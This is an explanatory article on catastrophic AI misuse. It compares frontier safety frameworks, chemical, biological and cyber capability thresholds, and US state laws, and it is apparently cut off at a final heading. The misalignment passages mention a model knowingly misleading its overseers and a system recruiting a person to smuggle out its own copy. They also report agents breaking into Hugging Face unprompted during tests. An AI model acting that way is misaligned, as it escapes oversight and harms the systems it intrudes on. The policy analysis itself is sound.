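# Catastrophic misuse of advanced AI: cyberattacks, weapon development and mass harm

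## What catastrophic misuse means and how developers came to track it

Catastrophic misuse of AI is people's deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm on a very large scale. Developers and governments worry chiefly about help with chemical and biological weapons and about large cyberattacks. A general-purpose model can be misused in these ways even if it wasn't built for harm. If it can explain a laboratory method to a medical student, it can explain the same method to someone who wants to hurt people, and if it can find flaws in software, it can help attackers exploit them as well as help developers fix them. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop chemical or biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts.

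Most leading developers now have a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. Much of the subject's vocabulary comes from these documents.

### Misuse, accident and misalignment

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sorts the ways AI could do severe harm by who, if anyone, intends it. In misuse, the user intends the harm and tells the system to do something its developer did not want, such as helping a hacker attack critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent, for example by giving its human overseers a convincing answer that it knows to be wrong. In an accident, which the paper calls a mistake, nobody intends harm. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might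 overload a line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. In the fourth category, structural risks, many people, organisations or AI systems interact badly and no single one is at fault.

Sorting harms this way is useful because each kind calls for different defenses. Ordinary testing and a gradual rollout do a lot to prevent accidents, since no adversary is looking for gaps. Someone intent on misuse will look for them, so the developer has to keep dangerous capabilities out of that person's reach. A misaligned system may itself work around the controls, so the developer has to attend to how it trains and supervises the system. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during internal security tests. OpenAI writes in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that nobody had instructed the agents to target Hugging Face,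 which makes the break-in a case of misalignment rather than misuse.

Real cases can fall into more than one category. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out a copy of itself. Solving one problem also doesn't solve the other. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that a highly capable AI aligned with human goals would still create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk. They think this tension between alignment and preventing misuse is avoidable in principle. The risk of misuse depends heavily on whose goals the system serves, since a model that puts its developer's prohibitions above its user's wishes will refuse a malicious user.

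That answer works only while the developer is well-meaning. Shah and colleagues define misuse as going against the developer's wishes, which leaves out cases where a company, or a government that controls it, directs the company's own system to do harm. The broader definition at the start of this section includes such cases. The frameworks deal mostly with outsiders, although OpenAI says its precautions for the most dangerous models must also hold against malicious insiders.

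### The basic terms

Uplift is the increase in what a person can do with AI over what the same person could do without it. For example, someone who has never repaired a bicycle might need three hours to fix a slipping gear with a manual and a search engine, but only one hour with a chatbot that can interpret photographs of the gear. The uplift is two hours. A professional mechanic would gain almost nothing from the same chatbot. The novice's uplift would be much larger if it were measured against working without a manual or search engine.

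The baseline for such a comparison is the set of tools assumed to be available without the AI in question, and developers choose it differently. For biological and chemical threats, OpenAI compares the help a model gives with what the tools of 2021 could provide. Anthropic first assesses a model against a fixed 2023 baseline, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include both companies. Others compare a new model with whatever is available at the time, including other AI models, a choice that matters for the later question of marginal risk.

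A threat actor is a person, group or state that might attempt an attack. Frameworks describe threat actors by skill and resources, for example as a novice with some technical training or a state programme with a moderate budget. A threat model describes how such an actor could use an AI model to cause a particular harm. According to the Frontier Model Forum, analysts may start with a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and ask where AI would help, or start with a model capability and ask how an attacker could use it. They consult specialists, run tabletop exercises and study the history of comparable technologies. The finished threat model lists the tasks the attacker has to complete, the model capabilities that would help, and the other tools the attacker would need.

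A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. It is usually described in words, as something a model could help a certain kind of person do, so the developer needs tests to tell whether a model has reached it. A safeguard is any measure that makes the harm less likely once the ability exists, such as training the model to refuse, vetting its users or protecting it from theft. The risk that remains despite safeguards is the residual risk.

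How much a safeguard can achieve depends on how people access the model. A hosted model runs on servers that its developer or another provider controls, and users reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The operator can watch for misuse, close accounts or withdraw the model. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters are publicly available for download. Parameters are the numbers, set during training, that determine the model's behaviour. Researchers and businesses with few resources benefit from open-weight models, but the developer cannot recall them, and users can run them unmonitored and remove their safeguards more easily.

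### From a named harm to a release decision

The frameworks differ in wording but follow the same reasoning. The developer names a harm, describes the capability that would enable it, tests the model for that capability, applies safeguards if the model has it, judges the remaining risk, and decides whether to release the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the company's policy, describes every step in some detail.

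OpenAI uses a threat model for each kind of harm it tracks to set two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, while a Critical model opens a route to severe harm that has no real precedent. OpenAI commits to having sufficient safeguards in place before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it commits to having them during development, whether or not it plans a release.

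OpenAI tests what a determined attacker could get from the model by using a version that almost never refuses, at its most capable settings and with the best supporting software. Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests, and staff decide in advance which scores would suggest that it has crossed a threshold. If the results leave doubt, slower work can follow, such as laboratory studies or evaluation by outside experts. OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding better ways to draw out a finished model's abilities. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of senior staff, weighs the results and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, which a test score alone does not settle.

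If the model lacks the capability, developers need no further argument for releasing it. Shah and colleagues call this an "inability" safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. Inability is the easier case to make, but developers are becoming less able to make it. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not capable enough to pose severe risks in biology or cybersecurity. Sixteen months later it had determined that Astra, a model in development, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

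Once a model has the capability, the developer has to show that the safeguards hold. OpenAI lists three kinds of claim it might try to support about safeguards against malicious users: that these users cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring would catch them before they did an unacceptable amount of harm, or that the people with access are trustworthy. It treats safeguards against a misaligned model separately. Staff choose how to measure each safeguard and what level it has to reach. Shah and colleagues would have the safeguards tested by a red team, a group whose job is to attack the system. They would give the team advantages, such as full knowledge of how the safeguards work, because a real attacker may put in far more effort.

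OpenAI's staff then write a report that matches each route to harm with the safeguards meant to block it and estimates the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose other conditions. The company's leadership makes the decision, and a board committee oversees it. The release can be partial. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI announced that a group of testers would be the first to use the model for advanced cybersecurity work, with wider defensive access to follow, and promised to say what risks remained.

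The Frontier Model Forum calls this an "if-then" structure: if a model shows a certain ability, then certain protections must follow. This lets a company commit to a response before the danger exists, without putting the protections in place years too early. The main weakness is the judgement of residual risk. An engineer estimating the chance of a reactor failure can often use records of how components have failed, but the Forum concedes that estimates for frontier AI are more qualitative, and that any numbers often come from consulting experts. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, observed in the March 2025 edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that there was no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable. Testing is also a weakness, because the results before release do not reliably predict what a model will do in the world, as the *International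 AI Safety Report 2026* warns. The structure therefore makes a company's reasoning easier to inspect, but two companies could follow it faithfully with the same model and reach different decisions.

### From voluntary policies towards law

METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Anthropic was the first company to adopt one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September of that year (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December. It graded models from low to critical in four areas, both before and after safeguards, though OpenAI called the levels speculative. OpenAI would release a model only if its grade after safeguards was medium or below, and develop it further only if that grade was high or below. The 2025 version dropped the low and medium grades and made release depend on whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize"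 the risk, which leaves more to the judgement of the Safety Advisory Group.

The practice of a few companies became a common promise at the AI Seoul Summit, which Britain and South Korea hosted in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, among them Google, Microsoft, Samsung and China's Zhipu.ai. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that the companies promised to publish frameworks stating when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They also promised not to develop or deploy systems whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. Four more companies joined later. Governments at the summit agreed to develop shared risk thresholds of their own. These might cover, for example, AI that helps people acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe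 AI risks*.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published frameworks by December 2025. The count excludes similar documents from IBM and Samsung, so the total depends on what qualifies as a framework. All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for released models, nine set capability thresholds, and eight state the conditions under which the company would halt development. Cohere and NVIDIA devote much of their frameworks to domain-specific risks that fall well short of catastrophe.

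Companies can also rewrite these policies. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and reported several lapses, including a round of tests that finished three days late and some tests that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy entirely, adding published safety goals and reports that quantify risk across all its deployed models, and it revised the new text three times by the end of May. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. In August 2026, when Astra may already have reached that level, OpenAI told reporters that the update was in progress.

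Legislators have begun to make parts of the practice compulsory. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and to explain how they define and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk, though developers still set those thresholds themselves. Companies that sign the Code of Practice under the EU AI Act commit to defining measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that the model in question has not reached. OpenAI now has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* with tiers for "systemic risk", a term it takes from the Code.

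The World Internet Conference examined the arrangements of 24 countries as they stood at the end of August 2026. Most had relatively well-prepared institutions, but fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for controlling how AI systems are deployed, or for reporting incidents and near misses.

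## How severe a harm must be, and which kinds are tracked

A developer following a frontier safety framework must first decide which harms are severe enough to plan for. Companies and legislators have set very different thresholds. An attack that killed 60 people could count as a catastrophe under California law but fall far below the level of harm OpenAI's framework is meant to prevent.

### Where the lines lie

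OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The company set this threshold high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, distinguishes two levels of harm but gives no figure for either. A Critical Capability Level (CCL) is the capability at which a model without safeguards may heighten the risk of "severe" harm. In April 2026 Google added a lower threshold, the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), for harm that is "significant" but not severe. So far it has set TCLs for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and for misaligned models, but not for cyberattacks.

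Anthropic does not give a number for how severe a harm must be. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, "catastrophic risk" refers to the most severe potential harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The company says it uses the term in its plain meaning and deals with statutory definitions in separate documents. The closest the policy comes to a threshold is a footnote about new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, which describes the concern as an event with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse.

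A company that sets no numerical threshold for harm can take seriously an attack that kills few people but paralyses a government. However, outsiders will find it hard to show that the company has misjudged a risk. They can more easily hold OpenAI to its figures, although "thousands" is imprecise.

Legislators needed something firmer. Under California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm has to arise from a single incident, and the model has to have done at least one of these things:

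- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. It also leaves out harm from information that people could find in much the same form in a source "other than a foundation model", meaning a general-purpose model trained on broad data. A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not another company's chatbot, to show that its model added nothing.

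New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now has the same figures, routes and exclusions as California's law. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) rewrote the Act to include them. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the Act applies from 1 January 2027, according to the legal summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both states first proposed a higher threshold for the number of people harmed. An earlier draft of the California bill set it at more than 100 people, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The version that New York's legislature first passed defined "critical harm" as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damages, as McKay reported in *NY Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Targeting Frontier AI Risks*.

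The laws can set a lower threshold than OpenAI's because crossing it has milder consequences. They mainly require large developers to publish a framework and report incidents. If such a harm occurs, a developer must tell California within 15 days of discovering it and New York within 72 hours. OpenAI, by contrast, uses its threshold to identify capabilities that could require it to withhold a model or halt its development.

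### Three invented events

Three invented events show how much the definitions differ. In the first, someone releases a chemical weapon made with expert-level help from a frontier model, and 60 people die. In the second, criminals set an AI agent to attack company networks on its own, and it destroys data and equipment worth $5 billion. In the third, attackers with expert-level help from a model kill 2,000 people in a biological attack.

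| Event | California and New York | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical attack, 60 deaths | Meets the definition | Falls short | No figure; perhaps "significant" | Falls short |
| Cyberattack, $5 billion | Meets the definition | Falls short | No figure | Falls short |
| Biological attack, 2,000 deaths | Meets the definition | Meets it narrowly | No figure; probably "severe" | Probably falls short |

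"Hundreds of billions" suggests at least $200 billion, which is forty times the loss in the second event. Two thousand is about the smallest death toll anyone would call "thousands". Anthropic's entry in the last row depends on interpretation, but an attack could devastate a city without destabilising global systems, and COVID-19 killed millions.

If a skilled hacker had directed the agent at every stage, the cyberattack would have caused the same damage, but neither state law would cover it unless the agent had also escaped its user's control. The agent would no longer have acted without meaningful supervision, so none of the three routes would apply. This is a strange result for anyone worried about misuse, since the standard case is a person deliberately using AI as a tool. For CBRN weapons, it is enough that the AI helps a human. The laws count damage to property, including intangible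 property, so lawyers could dispute whether the total should include sales lost during a shutdown. OpenAI's term "economic damage" clearly covers those losses.

The company definitions also differ from the laws in how they apply to an event that causes less harm than they specify. Developers use the definitions to classify what a model could do, before anything has happened. If a model helped someone kill 60 people with a chemical weapon, OpenAI could still find that it had crossed a threshold, because it might have helped someone else kill thousands.

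### OpenAI's five criteria

Severity is only one of five criteria that a risk has to meet before OpenAI tracks the ability behind it. Tracking means that staff test for the ability at every release the framework covers and prepare safeguards in advance. The criteria, which OpenAI based partly on Meta's framework, are as follows:

1. Plausible: staff can identify a causal route from frontier AI to the severe harm.
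2. Measurable: tests exist, or staff can build them, whose results closely follow the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: a plausible threat model leads to harm above OpenAI's line.
4. Net new: without frontier AI, existing tools (those of 2021, for example) could not bring about the same outcome at that scale, at that cost or in the hands of that threat actor.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy can prevent it once the event has occurred.

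Biological weapons best fit OpenAI's criteria for which harms to track. OpenAI can describe how a model might guide someone with basic technical training in making one, and specialists have written tests of the knowledge involved, including how to troubleshoot laboratory work. OpenAI estimates that a new agent as dangerous as the worst known ones could kill millions. Whether the harm is net new depends on who causes it. Governments built biological weapons long before AI, but a novice building one would be new. An epidemic spreads too slowly to count as instantaneous, but it still meets the fifth criterion because OpenAI believes society has few safeguards against one.

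OpenAI puts chemical weapons in the same category as biological ones but considers them potentially less severe, so it prioritizes biological tests and uses the results as indicators for both. A model that is unusually strong only in chemistry could therefore be harder to spot.

Cyberattack also meets the criteria, though the argument depends on the scenario. Criminals and states already mount large attacks, but OpenAI expects AI to change how much skilled labour they need. The threat could be a small number of attacks on military or industrial systems, where the damage would be immediate, or a great increase in ordinary attacks. Losses from ordinary attacks could reach a severe total, but only over months, while defenders repaired systems and fixed flaws. This second scenario fits the fifth criterion less well, even though OpenAI's lower cyber threshold explicitly covers an increase in volume.

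OpenAI's first framework included persuasion as a tracked category, but the company removed it in 2025. It wrote that the risks did not fit its criteria, without saying which ones they failed. Plausibility and measurability seem easier to establish, since researchers can test whether a conversation changes someone's mind. Severity is harder to show, because changed opinions could lead to thousands of deaths only through the decisions of many other people. Propaganda is also much older than AI, and it usually works slowly enough for others to answer it. OpenAI argues that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It bans using its products to manipulate political views, investigates influence operations, and has supported state bills on recording where digital content comes from.

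The second criterion is the most open to objection, because a harm can be severe even if nobody has found a way to test for it. OpenAI addresses this with research categories for abilities that do not yet meet the criteria. It commits to developing threat models and tests for these abilities, and it can later promote them to tracked categories. Until then, its promises about them are weaker than for tracked categories.

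### What governments list

The European Union's list is broader than OpenAI's. The safety chapter of the 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) applies only to providers of models with "systemic risk". According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the Code requires these providers to always assess CBRN threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

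Those categories are a minimum. Signatories also have to look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives examples such as major accidents and harm to democratic processes. CSET explains that a provider has to keep adding safeguards and reassessing until every risk it has identified is acceptable. A company that assessed only OpenAI's tracked categories would not satisfy the Code, because it would leave out manipulation.

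The US federal approach is much narrower. The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, creates a category of "covered frontier model" defined entirely by cyber capability. Federal agencies are to develop classified tests and set the qualifying score. The director of the National Security Agency then decides whether a model has reached that score, after consulting other officials.

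Developers can volunteer to have a model assessed. If it qualifies, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

Cyber capability is a sensible test given the order's aims, since most of its other provisions concern defending computer systems. Agencies must strengthen their networks, and a new clearinghouse will coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. Early access to a model that finds such flaws helps the people who have to repair them. But a model that was dangerous only in biology would not qualify for this particular channel to the government, however dangerous it was. The threshold is also classified, so outsiders can't compare it with the ones that developers publish.

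### Categories at the edge

#### Nuclear and radiological weapons

Nuclear weapons would pass any test of severity, but in 2025 OpenAI moved them from its tracked categories to its research categories. Its main argument is that a lack of information isn't what stops most people from building one. Basic design information is public, but a working weapon takes extensive, classified expertise, as well as material and equipment that are very hard to get. Without access to classified information, a company also can't study the problem fully, which weakens any test it might write.

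OpenAI still trains its models to refuse high-risk requests about these weapons and checks that they do. If it found that a model could give meaningful help, it would strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the US government. Its reasons apply mostly to nuclear weapons. It describes radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, as a related but distinct risk that is likely to be much less severe.

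Google puts all four kinds of weapon in one CBRN category with a single CCL, which covers help to actors with low to medium resources. Such actors are unlikely to build a nuclear weapon, and a model could reach the CCL by helping with biological weapons alone. Readers therefore can't tell much from the category's name about how closely Google examines nuclear risk.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but none for nuclear weapons, radiological weapons or cyberattacks. Its 2025 policy had thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons as a group. California law partly closes the gap on weapons, because its definition includes all four CBRN types and Anthropic has to address that definition in a separate compliance document.

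#### Weapons research by states

A chatbot that answers technical questions should give little uplift to a government with its own weapons laboratories, because that government already employs experts. This is a reason for frameworks to concentrate on individuals and small groups, but it no longer applies once AI can do the research itself.

Anthropic has a threshold for systems that could take over everything a large, leading research team does, or make such a team very much faster, in fields where rapid progress might threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI. For this threshold, the company currently evaluates only models' ability to do AI research, which it considers easier to assess and closer to what current systems do well. It also reasons that faster AI research would soon lead to the other dangers. If so, testing AI research gives a useful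 early warning. But a model could become very good at one branch of weapons work first, and these evaluations are not designed to detect that.

Anthropic recommends that developers of such systems show that using or stealing the model would not make anyone, even someone backed by a leading state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This recommendation treats states as possible attackers, but leaves open what a developer should do when its own government wants the model for lawful military research. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, so it doesn't cover that case.

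#### Harmful manipulation

Google's framework includes manipulation, which OpenAI dropped from its own. A model meets Google's threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably result. Google calls the threshold exploratory because research on manipulation as a severe risk has only begun.

Google and OpenAI seem to disagree less about the facts of manipulation than about what to do about them. Google also thinks that harm from manipulation would come more slowly than other harms and that society can defend itself. It concludes that very costly measures to protect a model with this ability from theft are not justified, but it still tests for the ability. OpenAI's fifth criterion excludes slow harm that others can remedy from its framework. Google's approach has the advantage of producing measurements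 before anyone is sure they are needed. Its weakness is that Google gives no figure for "severe" harm, and it is especially unclear what Google would count in the case of manipulation.

#### Conventional mass-casualty attacks

None of these frameworks or laws has a category for helping a person carry out a mass killing with conventional weapons. Severity alone can't explain the omission, since the attacks of 11 September 2001 killed almost 3,000 people. OpenAI's fourth criterion explains it better. People have committed such attacks with the tools available at the time, so a model's help would rarely make possible something that wasn't already.

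That is a reasonable way to decide which new abilities to test for, but it can give odd results in a legal definition. If a model gave expert advice to a bomber who then killed 200 people, the death toll would be four times California's threshold, but the event would not count because the help did not concern a CBRN weapon. The same killing would count if an AI agent had carried it out without supervision. Developers have to rely on their ordinary usage rules to prevent a case like the bomber's.

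### What a fixed list leaves out

One criticism of these definitions is that they ignore harms that are small individually but enormous in total. Suppose AI agents working without supervision stole $2,000 from each of a million people. The total loss would be $2 billion, twice the threshold in the California and New York laws, but if each theft were a separate incident, none would come near that threshold. Likewise, a hundred attacks that each killed 30 people would cause 3,000 deaths, but no single attack would reach the threshold of 50. OpenAI's definition has no single-incident rule, though its fifth criterion favours sudden harms over gradual ones.

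The companies reply that other policies cover lesser harms. OpenAI cites its wider safety measures, Google its general responsibility practices, and Anthropic its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. This fairly answers the charge that they neglect these harms. But the companies use the frameworks to set out when they would delay a release or stop development, so a harm outside the frameworks is less likely to lead to either. Google's TCLs partly meet the objection by adding a lower level of harm, but not yet for cyberattacks, where frequent smaller harms are easiest to imagine.

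The other criticism is that a list can only contain dangers that somebody has already thought of. Companies can revise their lists quickly, but legislators find it harder. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but it isn't required to review the definition of "catastrophic risk". In New York, the office that runs the state's law can use its annual report to recommend changes to any part of the Act.

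A company can foresee a danger and still not be ready when it arrives. In April 2025 OpenAI made long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction, a research category because the threat model was not yet mature. Fifteen months later its agents broke into Hugging Face. That August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Two weeks later it was still using that framework to rate Astra.

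## Thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test whether their models could help people with chemical and biological weapons, and each company has two thresholds for that help. The thresholds differ in whom the model helps, what it enables them to do and what the help is compared with, so a model could cross one company's threshold without crossing another's.

OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds date from April 2025, but OpenAI (2026) still called the framework that contains them the foundation of its approach in May 2026. Anthropic's wording comes from version 3.4 of its policy, which the company still listed as current on 2 December 2026.

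| Threshold | Who gets the help | Compared with | What the model makes possible | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Tools of 2021 | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | Adds safeguards before release |
| OpenAI: Critical | An expert, or nobody | Not stated | A highly dangerous new threat, or production of a biological threat without human intervention | Halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
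| Anthropic: non-novel weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | Not stated | Making or obtaining a potentially catastrophic weapon, and using it | Keeps its current protections or better ones |
| Anthropic: novel weapons | A well-resourced team | AI models of 2023 | Developing and using a new weapon without a world-leading specialist | Extends protections at least as strong to more uses |
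| Google: TCL | Actors with low to medium resources | No generative AI | A material risk of attacks that do significant but not severe harm | Adds safeguards and assesses the remaining risk |
| Google: CCL | Actors with low to medium resources | No generative AI | Additional expected harm on a severe scale | Also writes a safety case |

### Who gets the help

OpenAI uses "novice" to mean anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of such a background. Both companies are concerned that a lack of expertise now stops many people from making a weapon, and that a good enough model could supply that expertise. OpenAI expects a High model without safeguards to make attacks by non-state groups more likely and more frequent.

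Google classifies people by resources rather than by knowledge. A trained biologist working alone with little money is a low-resourced actor under Google's threshold but not a novice under OpenAI's. A model that helped only such people could cross Google's CCL without reaching OpenAI's High threshold.

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns a much stronger group, such as a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of leading universities. The company says it chose a team that a real attacker could plausibly assemble. The team would still lack a world-leading specialist, of whom Anthropic estimates there are only hundreds. A model crosses the threshold if it can take the place of such a specialist at every stage from designing the weapon to using it.

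To reach OpenAI's Critical threshold, a model must give experts something they lack or do the work without human involvement.

### What the help is compared with

OpenAI's baseline is unlimited access to the tools of 2021, which include search engines, textbooks and scientific papers but not ChatGPT. Google's baseline, a world without generative AI, is nearly the same. Under both baselines, almost everything a modern chatbot adds counts as uplift. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses the best AI models of 2023 as an example of the baseline, so help those models could already give does not count.

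The choice of baseline matters most when a new model is only slightly better than those of 2023. Suppose novices answer 40 per cent of a set of written questions correctly with the tools of 2021, 60 per cent with a 2023 chatbot, and 65 per cent with the new model. The uplift is 25 percentage points over the 2021 tools and 5 over the 2023 chatbot. The choice matters less as models improve, because their lead over both baselines grows.

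All three baselines stay fixed, so they capture gains that build up over several releases. If developers compared each model only with the one before it, and five releases in a row each raised novices' scores by 5 points, no single release would look alarming, even though scores would have risen by 25 points in total. However, a fixed baseline gets harder to reproduce over time. To measure uplift over the tools of 2021, researchers need a comparison group that works without modern AI, but ordinary search engines now display answers written by AI.

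When Google decides whether to release a model that has crossed one of its critical capability levels (CCLs), it considers what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. If a rival's model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that releasing its own adds little risk. Google can therefore release a model that far exceeds the CCL on the grounds that similar help is already available.

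### Known and novel weapons

OpenAI's High threshold covers only known threats. A model reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a new threat about as dangerous as the agents in the highest-risk class of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Those agents spread easily and kill many of the people they infect. A model also reaches Critical if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole process of engineering or producing a biological threat, known or new, without human intervention.

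Anthropic has no equivalent of that automation test. A model that could produce a known biological weapon by itself would fall under Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons, and the company would plan to keep or improve its existing protections. OpenAI would halt further development of such a model until it had worked out what safeguards were sufficient. This is probably the largest practical difference between the two policies, although another of Anthropic's thresholds, such as the one for automated research, might also apply to a model that capable.

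Both companies treat new weapons as the greater danger, and Anthropic recommends stronger security for models that could help create them. It says developers should make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require Security Level 4, which the research organisation RAND designed to stop states from stealing a model's parameters. Google recommends a level between RAND's second and third for its CCL. It reasons that the people who would gain most from the model's help have low to medium resources and are unlikely to be able to steal it.

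### Words without numbers

OpenAI's High threshold requires "meaningful counterfactual assistance", where "counterfactual" means help that a person could not have got from the baseline tools. Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons covers a model that can "significantly help" people, and Google's TCL refers to a "material risk". None of the companies quantifies these terms.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the High threshold could mean enabling 0.01 per cent of novices to create a weapon, or all of them. If 100,000 novices tried, ten would succeed in the first case and all 100,000 in the second.

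It is also unclear how to measure a change. If a novice's chance of success rose from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, it would triple but remain tiny. A rise from 40 to 45 per cent is proportionally small, but it would mean 5,000 more successes among 100,000 people. Either could count as significant. The statistical definition doesn't help, because it only requires that chance alone would rarely produce the result. A very large trial can find a statistically significant effect that makes little practical difference, and a small trial can miss a large effect.

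Google's phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale" is also ambiguous. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose a model raised the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 50,000 people by 0.1 percentage points. The attack would be severe on any definition, but the additional expected harm would be 50 deaths a year. The model would cross the threshold if "severe scale" refers to the attack, but not if it refers to the expected harm.

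The companies admit that their assessments involve judgement. Google says that some of its analysis will be subjective because the science is still developing. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and it concedes that two developers could have very different ideas of a good assessment. It would prefer third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough.

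A numerical threshold is also difficult in practice because no one can ethically test how many novices would succeed in making a weapon. Researchers have to use substitutes such as written questions and harmless laboratory tasks. A company could set an exact pass mark for one of these, and people could still disagree about what it implied for real attacks. But publishing the mark would make it harder for the company to change its standard after seeing the results.

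The same critic doubted that the vagueness matters much for models that users reach through a developer's servers. In the critic's view, small-scale misuse would probably happen and be discovered before large-scale misuse, and the developer could then withdraw the model. This is plausible for attacks that criminals repeat and gradually expand, but less reassuring for biological weapons, because the first successful attack could be catastrophic.

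### Classifying an invented model

Suppose a company tests a new model in three ways. Novices using the model correctly answer 65 per cent of written questions about laboratory work, compared with 40 per cent for novices using tools available in 2021. In a laboratory trial with harmless tasks, novices with the model succeed slightly more often than those without it, but the trial is too small to show whether the model caused the improvement. Professional biologists using the model finish their planning and data analysis in 30 per cent less time.

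This model clearly meets none of the six thresholds. It misses OpenAI's Critical threshold because saving an expert time doesn't necessarily enable that expert to create a new threat, and the tests gave no sign that the model could run a laboratory by itself. On this evidence, it also misses Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, which concerns a model that can replace a specialist the team doesn't have. The biologists worked faster at things they already knew how to do. A careful assessor would still test directly whether the model can replace a missing specialist.

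It remains undecided whether models have reached OpenAI's High threshold or Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons. The written results show that novices gained knowledge, but both thresholds concern whether people can produce or obtain a weapon. The laboratory trial comes closer to measuring that, but its result was unclear, and a larger trial might find an effect. The experts' time savings don't count towards either threshold. Anthropic's may be harder to reach, because people must also be able to use the weapon, and the weapon must have serious potential for catastrophe.

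It is also unclear whether Google's thresholds have been met, but the time and effort experts save could matter for them, since an expert may have few resources. The TCL is easier to reach than the CCL because it doesn't require the harm to be severe. Whether either has been reached depends on which attack scenarios Google uses as its reference, and the text of the thresholds doesn't describe them.

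### When a developer cannot rule a capability out

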